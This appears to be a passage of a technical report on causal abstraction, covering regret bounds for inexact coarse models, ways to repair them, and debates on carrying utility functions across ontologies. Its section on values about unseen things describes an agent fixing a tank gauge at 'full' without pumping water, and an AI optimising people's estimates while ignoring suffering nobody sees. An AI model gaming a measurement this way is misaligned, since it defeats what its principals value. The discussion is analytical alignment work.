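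### From errors to regret

Let V(a) be the expected value of u∘τ for action a in the fine model, and W(a) the expected utility of its image in the coarse model. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every action. If a is the best action according to the coarse model and b is the best in the fine model, then

V(a) ≥ W(a) − ε ≥ W(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The regret is therefore at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, if one action leads another by more than 2ε in the coarse model, it is also better in the fine model.

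For the unequal pumps ε is 2, so the regret is at most 2ε, or 4. The actual regret is 1. The coarse values of running none, one and both are 1, 2 and 3. These values differ by less than 4, so the coarse ranking isn't guaranteed to hold in the finer model, and running A alone is better than running both. The 2ε bound can't be improved without more information. If there is only enough power for exactly one pump, the coarse model gives each pump a value of 2, and an operator who picks B gets 0 instead of 4.

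Knowing the error of each action separately gives a tighter limit. If the errors of a and b are at most ε_a and ε_b, then

V(b) − V(a) ≤ ε_a + ε_b − (W(a) − W(b)).

The coarse model is correct about running both pumps, is wrong by 2 about running pump A alone, and rates running both higher by 1. The bound on the regret is therefore 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the actual regret. Dyer and colleagues prove a version that uses the same ε for every action, which would give a bound of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 here.

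If A alone fills the tank with probability 0.5 + d and B alone with probability 0.5 − d, the error for a single pump is 10d. The general rule requires a lead of more than 20d, so with leads of 1 it guarantees the coarse ranking only when d is below 0.05. With separate errors, the ranking is safe for any d below 0.1, the same threshold that comparing the intervals gave earlier.

An error that is the same for every action does not change how the actions rank. If the tank filled 10 percentage points more often than the coarse model predicts, whatever the pumps did, every coarse value would be too low by 1 and every ranking would still be right. It is therefore worth adding a constant to the coarse values before applying the rule, chosen to make the largest error as small as possible.

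### Bounds for bandit problems

The earlier bound on the difference in expected reward is Proposition 4.1 of Zennaro and colleagues, and it equals the reward discrepancy plus the consistency error. The proof adds the change in average reward from relabelling the fine reward to the change from then switching to the coarse model's own distribution. With a pulled-back utility, only the second change matters, so the proposition gives a bound on the utility error like those above.

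Under their Lemma 5.4, the best action stays the best if the two errors add up to at most half the gap between the best and second-best fine actions, but the proof requires them to add up to less than half. Suppose two actions have certain utilities of 1 and 0 in the fine model, and both have utility 0.5 in the coarse model. The error is 0.5, exactly half the gap, and the actions tie in the coarse model. The lemma also uses the gap in the fine model, which a user of the coarse model doesn't know. The rule about leads of more than 2ε uses only the coarse values.

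In a bandit problem, the learner has to estimate rewards from trials. Zennaro and colleagues consider a learner that carries estimates from the fine model over to the coarse one, with rewards between 0 and 1 and numbers of trials that don't depend on the results. With probability at least 1 − δ, each estimate is off by at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + e + (any error from converting average rewards),

where n is the number of trials of the fine action and e is the consistency error. The last term vanishes if the map between rewards is linear. With δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.27 after 100 trials and 0.027 after 10,000. However many trials the learner runs, e remains. The learner can then discard any action whose highest plausible value is below the lowest plausible value of another.

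Dyer and colleagues search the coarse model first. They prove that the best fine action maps to a coarse action whose value is within 2(e + s) of the best coarse value, where s is the reward discrepancy. A learner that discards only coarse actions below that threshold will therefore keep the best fine action, as long as it runs enough coarse trials to estimate their values well. The total regret is then at most the regret from the coarse trials, plus the usual bound for a standard algorithm run on the surviving actions, plus twice the largest gap between any action and the best one. The method helps if coarse trials add little regret and few actions survive.

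The epidemic simulation described earlier tried a range of thresholds and averaged ten runs for each. Small thresholds did best because the best community to lock down belonged to the best coarse community, so discarding the other coarse communities rarely hurt the results. The simulation shows the gain when the coarse ranking puts the right community first, but it doesn't test whether the threshold protects a learner when the ranking is wrong.

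The difference in scale between the two models' rewards would also make the guaranteed threshold useless in this simulation unless the rewards were rescaled. The reward is minus the number of infections, added up over time. The fine model counts infections among 1,000 people at 101 moments, and the coarse model among 200 people at 26 moments. If similar proportions are infected, the coarse totals are about 19 times smaller. Since e + s can't be less than the difference in expected rewards between the models, the threshold would be larger than any gap between coarse actions, and the learner would discard no actions.

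The learner also has to know e + s in advance. Dyer and colleagues suggest that an expert might supply an upper limit, but they accept that this is unrealistic for simulators that nobody can interpret. Measuring the error would take many experiments because it is the worst case over all the interventions.

### Average error and worst-case error

Many methods for learning an abstraction map minimise the average error over a list of interventions. This is sensible for predicting interventions that occur as often as they do in the list, but it doesn't protect an agent that picks the intervention with the highest predicted value.

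Suppose an engineer weights the four pump settings by how often the site has used them, giving 49% each to neither pump and both pumps, and 1% each to A alone and B alone. The average distance is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the average utility error is 0.04. If the error were at most 0.04 for every action, the regret would be at most twice that, or 0.08. The actual regret is 1, because the best action has a weight of only 1% in the average.

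An agent that maximises utility in the coarse model can also end up choosing actions that the model overvalues. Suppose the site has power for at most one pump. The coarse model values running one pump at 2 and running none at 1, so the operator runs one. If it is pump B, the result is worth 0, less than running none.

An average error limits regret once it is divided by the minimum action weight. If the average utility error is ē and no action has a weight below w, the errors of any two actions add up to at most ē/w, so the regret can't exceed ē/w. Here the limit is 0.04/0.01 = 4. As the list of actions grows and the weights shrink, the limit becomes too large to be useful.

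Averaging over the realisations of one coarse action raises the same problem. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* justifies this kind of average with the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the right average temperature, but nobody means that by setting the thermostat, and a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do it. The average is reasonable as long as the heater determines how the warmth spreads. An agent that controls the air directly and gains from a very hot corner might choose a realisation that has almost no weight in the average.

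### Uncertainty about the noise

The error measures so far require a known noise distribution. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* drops this requirement. It looks for a map whose error is small for every noise distribution within a given Wasserstein-2 distance of the one estimated from data. With a distance of zero, this is the usual search for an exact transformation. With a larger distance, the map must work for more distributions. The algorithm alternates between changing the noise distribution to increase the error and changing the map, which must be linear, to reduce it.

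In the river variant of the pumps, A alone fills the tank when the river is high and B alone fills it when the river is low. If the river is high on a fraction r of days, the distance for a single pump is |r − 0.5|. Suppose the owner is confident that the noise distribution has r between 0.4 and 0.6. The utility error for a single pump is then at most 1, and the other settings have no error. In the coarse model, running both pumps leads by 1, so it is at least as good as any other setting throughout that range. In the wet year with r = 0.8, A alone would be worth 5.

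The paper shows how to choose the distance so that the true noise distribution falls within it with high probability. For models with more than two variables, the required distance shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With six variables, halving it takes about 64 times as many samples.

The definition also requires every fine noise distribution in the set to match every coarse one, which is stricter than a uniform transformation, where each fine distribution needs only some coarse one to match it. Even the original, equal pumps would show an error once the coin tosses could vary, because they could vary differently in the two models. An owner who would update both models together can therefore expect a smaller error than the worst case.

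The learned maps were all tested on shifted data. On images of coloured digits, the average error was 215 for the robust method, 471 for the next best alternative, and about 22,200 for the non-robust version of the same method. On battery manufacturing data, the robust and non-robust methods had errors of 297 and 320, with standard deviations of around 150, so this is weak evidence that robustness helps. On simulated linear systems with unshifted data, the non-robust method was slightly better.

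For an agent choosing between actions, the method's main limitation is that it takes the worst case over noise but only the average over interventions. The paper says this is for computational practicality, and its definition of the error also allows the worst case over both. The test scores are also averages over interventions, so a map with a good score could still be badly wrong about the one action the agent would choose.

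### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Another approach is to put the uncertainty into the coarse model itself. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) does this for Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The running example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. It has 93 states on a 3 by 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 by 100 grid.

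They merge states that share the same reasons for being good or bad, such as having little charge left. The reasons are minimal sets of conditions on the state variables that guarantee a high or low chance of success. They don't use structural equations or the commuting square, but they face the same problem, that merged states may behave differently. They compare three ways of dealing with it:

- A weighted average gives the merged state the average of the original probabilities.
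- An interval model records the lowest and highest probability of each transition.
- A game adds an opponent, who picks one of the merged states before the agent acts.

In one example from Schmidt and colleagues, an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.1 from one of two merged states and never from the other. Averaging gives 0.05, while the interval model keeps the range from 0 to 0.1. They prove that the best achievable chance of success in the original model always lies between the worst-case and best-case values of the interval model, and that the same holds for the game model. The value from the weighted average can be too high or too low, and the size of the error can't be determined from the averaged model alone.

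The coarse pump model resembles the weighted average, with a probability of 0.5 for "one pump". An interval model would give a probability of 0.3 to 0.7, and so the same range of values as before, 0 to 4. An operator who chooses by the worst case runs both pumps, which is worth exactly 3. No alternative is worth more than 4, so the regret is at most 1. Using separate errors gave the same limit above, but the interval model also works for long sequences of actions.

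The river example shows how intervals and games differ. Suppose the operator can run only one pump at a time and the coarse model merges "river high" with "river low". In the interval model, each pump fills the tank with a probability between 0 and 1, so in the worst case neither works. In the game, the opponent chooses a river level first and the operator then picks the pump that works, so the tank always fills. The game's answer is correct for an operator who can see the river, but an operator who can't see it can't follow that strategy.

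In the experiments, many merged models were much smaller than the originals and still produced nearly optimal strategies. Games gave the best results overall. Finding the reasons currently requires solving the full model first, which removes most of the benefit of a smaller one. Schmidt and colleagues hope to avoid this by finding the reasons in a small version of a problem and reusing them in larger versions, which often worked in their tests. The experiments cover only the probability of reaching or avoiding certain states, which amounts to a utility of 1 or 0. They leave out goals that add up rewards along the way, because the software can't yet check these for some interval models.

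## Repairing the models or the utility, and whether the result is what was valued

A bound on regret limits how much expected utility an operator might lose by using an inexact map. The operator can instead change the models, the list of interventions or the utility until the square commutes again. The choice of repair matters, as the example of the unequal pumps shows. Pump A alone fills the tank with probability 0.7 and pump B alone with probability 0.3, and the utility remains u = 10L − 3F. The table gives the results of five repairs, calculated here for this invented system.

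| Repair | Coarse value of running one pump | Operator's choice | What that choice is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Both pumps | 3 |
| Split "one pump" into "A alone" and "B alone" | 4 for A, 0 for B | A alone | 4 |
| Take both single-pump settings off the list | No value | Both pumps | 3 |
| Take B alone and doing nothing off the list | 4 | A alone | 4 |
| Choose the single pump by tossing a coin | 2 | Both pumps | 3 |
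| Move the choice of pump into the noise | 2 | Both pumps | 3 |

All five repairs make the coarse model exact, but three of them leave the operator with the same choice and result as before. Exactness means the coarse model is right about the actions it covers, and in those three cases it doesn't cover running A alone.

### Splitting a coarse variable

The most direct repair replaces F with a variable that has four values: neither pump, A alone, B alone and both. Let τ′ map the fine model to this refined model, and let ρ map the refined model to the old coarse one by counting the pumps. Applying τ′ and then ρ gives τ, so pulling the old utility u back along ρ and then along τ′ gives (u∘ρ)∘τ′ = u∘τ. Every fine state therefore keeps the value it had. Only the predictions improve, and the operator can now see that A alone is worth 4.

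The old utility still gives "A alone, tank full" and "B alone, tank full" the same number. If the owner dislikes pump A's noise, the refined model can represent that preference, but the split doesn't add it to the utility.

Refining the coarse model makes it larger. The refined pump model has eight states, as many as the fine model. In larger systems, a refined model can still be much smaller than the fine one. Suppose a site has five strong pumps and five weak ones, and the tank depends only on how many of each are running. The fine model has 1,024 pump settings, while separate counts for strong and weak pumps have 36 and a single count of running pumps has 11. Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition fails wherever two members of a fibre lead to different coarse results, so it shows which fibres to split. Checking the condition requires knowing the fine equations or running the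 experiments, and the split may need to change later. If one strong pump wore out, the model would need a separate variable for it, and the 36 settings would become 60.

### Restricting the admissible interventions

If the operator removes both single-pump settings from the list, the original coarse model is exact for everything that remains. But an agent that has the fine model and maximises u∘τ has a reason to choose a setting that is not on the list, because A alone is worth 4 and the best pump setting still on the list is worth 3. The restriction holds only if something other than the utility enforces it, such as a lock on the switches.

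It is better to remove B alone. "Run one pump" then has a single realisation, and the coarse equation can give it the correct probability of 0.7. If the coarse noise variables stay independent, doing nothing must also come off the list, because the changed model predicts that the tank at an untouched site is full 60% of the time, and the true figure is 50%.

### Fixing how realisations are chosen

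The operator can instead define "run one pump" as tossing a fair coin and running the pump it picks, which turns the even intervention kernel described earlier into a rule for choosing the pump. A coin that picks A with probability q fills the tank with probability 0.3 + 0.4q, so only a fair coin matches the coarse model's prediction of 0.5.

This repair suits an operator who can't choose the pump, for example because a remote controller starts whichever one is ready. An operator who can choose gives up 2 by tossing the coin instead of running A.

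### Moving the lost detail into the noise

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, a later paper by Xia and Bareinboim, offers a general construction called a projected abstraction. It divides each problematic fine variable into an observed part, which the coarse model keeps, and an unobserved part, which becomes noise. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a function δ that recovers the original value from the two parts. For the pumps, the observed part is F, and the unobserved part H records which pump is running when only one is.
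2. Give the unobserved part a distribution. Each original value gets the probability it has in the fine model, given the coarse value and the variable's direct causes. For the pumps, H is A or B with equal probability.
3. Build each coarse equation by recovering the fine values with δ, applying the fine equations and mapping the result up. The coarse tank fills with probability 0.7 if F = 1 and H = A, and with probability 0.3 if F = 1 and H = B.

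The paper proves that the resulting model matches the fine one on every query, including counterfactual ones. The match depends on treating a coarse intervention as a random choice among its realisations, with the probabilities from step 2. For the pumps, this is the coin toss again, with the odds set by how the system behaves without intervention.

Those odds can depend on other variables. In the insurance example, the unobserved part is which of the two cheap plans a customer has, and its odds differ between the two companies. Putting a customer on a cheap plan in the coarse model therefore keeps the success rates given earlier, 74% at the first company and 26% at the second. The paper's model gives each company half the customers, so the overall rate is 50%. The paper prints 59.6%, which would be correct if the first company had 70% of the customers.

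The coarse graph therefore needs an arrow from the company to the claim, which the fine graph doesn't have. Similarly, if cheap electricity at night made only pump A run more often, the coarse pump model would need an arrow from the electricity price to the tank, although the price acts only through the pumps. The paper gives rules for adding such arrows and shows that standard methods for estimating causal effects from data apply to the enlarged graph.

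Other distributions for the unobserved part would also give a projected abstraction, so using past frequencies is a decision about what "a cheap plan" means. If a regulator allowed only the good cheap plan, 90% of claims would succeed. The coarse utility also can't refer to the unobserved part, since it can refer to F and L but not to H.

### Adding a value judgement

The owner can supply the missing preference. Suppose she says pump A's noise is worth −2 to her. This could mean that the noise adds to the cost of 3 per pump, so A costs 5 and B costs 3. Or the 3 may have been her rough average for a pump, noise included, so A costs 4 and B costs 2. The table uses the pumps of unequal strength.

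| Pumps running | Pulled-back utility | Noise on top of the 3 | Noise already in the average of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Running A alone is the best setting if the noise is counted in addition to the average, but it ties with running both if the average already included the noise. We can't tell from the original utility which she meant, because it gives both pumps the same number.

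This repair also needs the split, because the new utility varies within a fibre. It can require many more judgements from the owner. At the site with ten pumps, moving from 11 counts to 36 could require 25 new judgements for each state of the tank, even if she keeps her old values as averages. Assuming that each pump adds a fixed cost would reduce these to one, the difference in cost between a strong pump and a weak one.

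### The objection from indifference

One objection is that a pulled-back utility can misstate what a person values even when the map needs no repair, because it assigns equal utility to realisations that she would distinguish once she learned about them. Take the equal pumps again, with enough power for only one, so that the pulled-back utility ranks A and B equally. The owner then learns that pump A stands under a neighbour's bedroom and keeps him awake, and she wants B. The square still commutes, and u∘τ still ranks A and B equally.

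One reply is that her coarse variables were incomplete. She already cared about her neighbour, but F and L left him out, so u was never her whole utility. Another is that her values changed. She had no preference between the pumps until she heard about the bedroom, and u was accurate until then.

Both replies accept that u∘τ carries u over correctly, but they disagree about what an agent should have done before she knew about the bedroom. Suppose the agent did know and ran pump A. If her variables were incomplete, the agent did something she already had reason to dislike, and it should have asked her. If her values changed, the agent made no mistake at the time.

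### Composition as a default

*Rescuing the utility function*, an Arbital essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, supports composition as a default. It holds that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y should take over X's role in the utility function unless there is a further argument against this.

The essay imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing fast particles gives them no warm feeling, and some of them conclude with horror that warmth doesn't exist. Yudkowsky separates the fact that physics has no basic ingredient called heat from the value judgement that only basic ingredients can matter. Nobody has to accept that judgement, and warm water still contains what these people wanted.

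He concedes that consistency doesn't settle the matter, since someone who had stopped caring about warmth altogether would be as consistent as someone who now cared about moving particles. He appeals instead to people who haven't made up their minds, arguing that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

This is a good reason to carry the old value over to something, but it doesn't show that every realisation should get the same value. The essay also says that a successful translation should add up to normality, so that a person who preferred warm summers to cold winters still does. Several utilities on the finer model can pass that test. For example, if the equal pumps cost 5 and 1 to run instead of 3 each, an owner who had only compared doing nothing, running neither pump and running both would notice no change.

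The essay allows for exceptions. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, both would inherit the value by default. But people might feel differently about them after learning that they are physically different, and it would then be less obvious which should inherit the value. The owner who learns about the bedroom is in a similar position.

Yudkowsky sometimes prefers to go back a step instead of composing. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that the fluid was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, they could look for the nearest thing to the fluid, perhaps electricity, or return to their original liking for warmth. Yudkowsky finds returning more appealing when the explicit theory rested on a factual mistake.

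The difference can change a decision. Suppose the owner of the unequal pumps subtracted 3 from her utility for each running pump only because she thought its electricity cost that much, and the electricity turns out to be free. The pulled-back utility is still 4 for running A alone and 3 for running both. Without the mistaken term, the values are 7 and 9, so running both is better. Before composing a utility with a map, it is worth checking why the utility has its terms.

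### Doubts that a principled translation exists

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, is more sceptical. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house, with a utility defined over everyday objects. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, so the utility function receives inputs it can't handle and the robot crashes. In this report's terms, the robot has a fine model and a coarse utility but no τ.

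Dai thinks people are in much the same situation. Their values refer to themselves, other people and ordinary matter, and treat all three as basic. People keep this old model and use physical formulas when they need better predictions, without translating their values into physics. This lets them avoid deciding which patterns of particles count as pain, or as themselves. He doubts this would still work in a future where people could have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

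A comment on the post gives the example of someone who values equality and so may want every person's views to count equally. If one person makes a thousand copies of himself, a map from physical states to "the number of people" could give one or a thousand. The old value doesn't determine which is right, because it rested on the assumption that nobody could copy a mind.

Dai doubts that anyone can find a map that isn't arbitrary, since evolution put the old model together piecemeal, though he doesn't reject composition itself. He also raises the possibility that no translation is acceptable. One commenter replies that there are too many acceptable translations, because requiring the robot to still collect change in its old house leaves many possible. The results on rival maps support the commenter, but they don't remove Dai's worry, because thousands of equally good maps are no more help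 than none to a person who refuses to choose arbitrarily.

Dai and Yudkowsky also differ about religion. Yudkowsky uses the loss of belief in God as a case for going back to earlier intuitions. Dai doubts that it is an ontological crisis, because a world without gods is the special case where the number of gods is zero. The map is then trivial, and the utility pulls back unchanged. But another commenter describes a believer who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. Without God, the choice depends entirely on the lower-ranked values, which the believer may never have had to work out.

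A further reply to Dai is that the map already exists, because people's minds turn the world into a model and the model into a judgement. Composing those two processes gives a judgement about the world, which is u∘τ with the person's own perception as τ. The commenter adds that people who examine the combined process may dislike some of what it does and want to change it, but that this doesn't make the original process meaningless.

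### Values about things that nobody sees

Using perception as the map runs into a problem that Wentworth describes in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI trying to learn his preferences shows him pictures of two possible worlds. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks the two worlds about equally even though he prefers the one without the genocide. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* points out that an AI relying only on such rankings will optimise people's estimates of what they value, and so will treat suffering nobody can see as acceptable.

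The pumps example shows this if we add a gauge that displays whether the tank is full. Suppose one map takes L from the gauge and another takes it from the water, and the gauge is always right unless someone tampers with it. If the list of interventions contains setting the pumps and setting the gauge, both maps make the square commute. Setting the gauge maps to do(L = 1) or do(L = 0) under the gauge map and to doing nothing under the water map. If an agent switches off both pumps and fixes the gauge at "full", the result is worth 10 under the gauge map and 1 under the water map. The causal tests can't show that the owner wanted water rather than a full reading.

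Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly. Such a variable may not correspond to anything in the AI's model or in the physical world. If it does, composition still applies, but the utility should be composed with the map to that variable, not the map to the evidence for it.

His example supports the view that the owner's variables were incomplete. The person in it already preferred the world without the genocide but hadn't noticed the difference. It would be odd to say he acquires a new value when someone points it out.

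### Extensions that agree only on the old cases

In *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts, Stuart Armstrong treats composition as a constraint that may leave much of the new utility undecided. A model there consists of features, the environments in which it applies, and a probability distribution. A refinement covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. A map q sends some of the refined environments to the old ones, and a reward R* is a refactoring of the old reward R if R* = R∘q wherever q applies.

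In Armstrong's example, a reward counts the red objects in a collection where every red object is a smooth cube and every blue one is a furry egg. Counting smooth objects works equally well as a refactoring of the reward, until a furry red cube turns up and the two counts disagree. Armstrong says that a reward has splintered when natural refactorings of it disagree, and he recommends that an AI then act more cautiously or ask for guidance. The word "natural" is meant to exclude contrivances such as "count all red objects except this one". He admits that the word is vague and that the definition depends on how much error one accepts.

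His slides on "generalised" models mention a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia existed, the same acts could serve all three loyalties, but its break-up brought those loyalties into conflict.

A discussion of the instruction *Go west, young man!* makes the same point. Someone who wants to maximise the distance travelled westward would board a space station that orbits westward. Someone whose utility depends on longitude would stop just east of the line where the map's numbering restarts. Someone after a pot of gold a few miles away would stop at the gold. All three begin by walking west, and the instruction doesn't distinguish between them. One commenter suggests asking why the person gave the instruction. Another thinks that most moral preferences are just as underdefined once their interpretations recommend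 different actions, and gives purity as an example.

Armstrong also distinguishes people who have a preference but haven't described it in enough detail from people whose preference is fundamentally undefined. More feedback helps in the first case, but in the second it isn't enough, and someone has to resolve the ambiguity. The two replies to the objection differ in a similar way.

His definition of splintering misses some changes that matter for a utility because it compares only probabilities without interventions. By that standard, a fine model with unequal pumps is a good refinement of the coarse one, since the two agree when nobody intervenes. The map covers every fine state, so the only exact refactoring is u∘τ and nothing splinters, although "run one pump" no longer has a single value. The definition misses the problem in the bedroom example for the same reason.

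### Incomplete variables or changed values

One way to choose between the replies is to look for an earlier preference that explains the new one. If the owner would have said a year ago, when asked, that she minded keeping her neighbour awake, then the coarse model lacked a variable for his sleep. Adding that variable and pulling back the enlarged utility gives the right answer without adding a new value. The case of the thousand copies is different, because a person who had never considered copying might have no earlier attitude that implied an answer, and whatever they decided would then be a new judgement.

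Arbital suggests a related test of asking what someone would have thought if they had always known the facts and nobody had encouraged them to panic. The condition about panic matters because the objection from indifference assumes that a person's reaction to new details reveals what they value. The people who lost interest in warmth after picturing particles were also drawing a new distinction. If every such reaction counted, learning what a valued thing consists of could destroy its value merely because the description was unfamiliar.

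An agent may have to act before anyone has settled this. When the pumps are equal and there is power for only one, it can run B if there is any hint that the owner would mind the noise, because u∘τ gives both choices the same value. When the pumps are unequal, avoiding the noise lowers u∘τ by at least 3, the difference between running A alone and running neither pump, so asking the owner is worthwhile only if she might dislike the noise by more than that.
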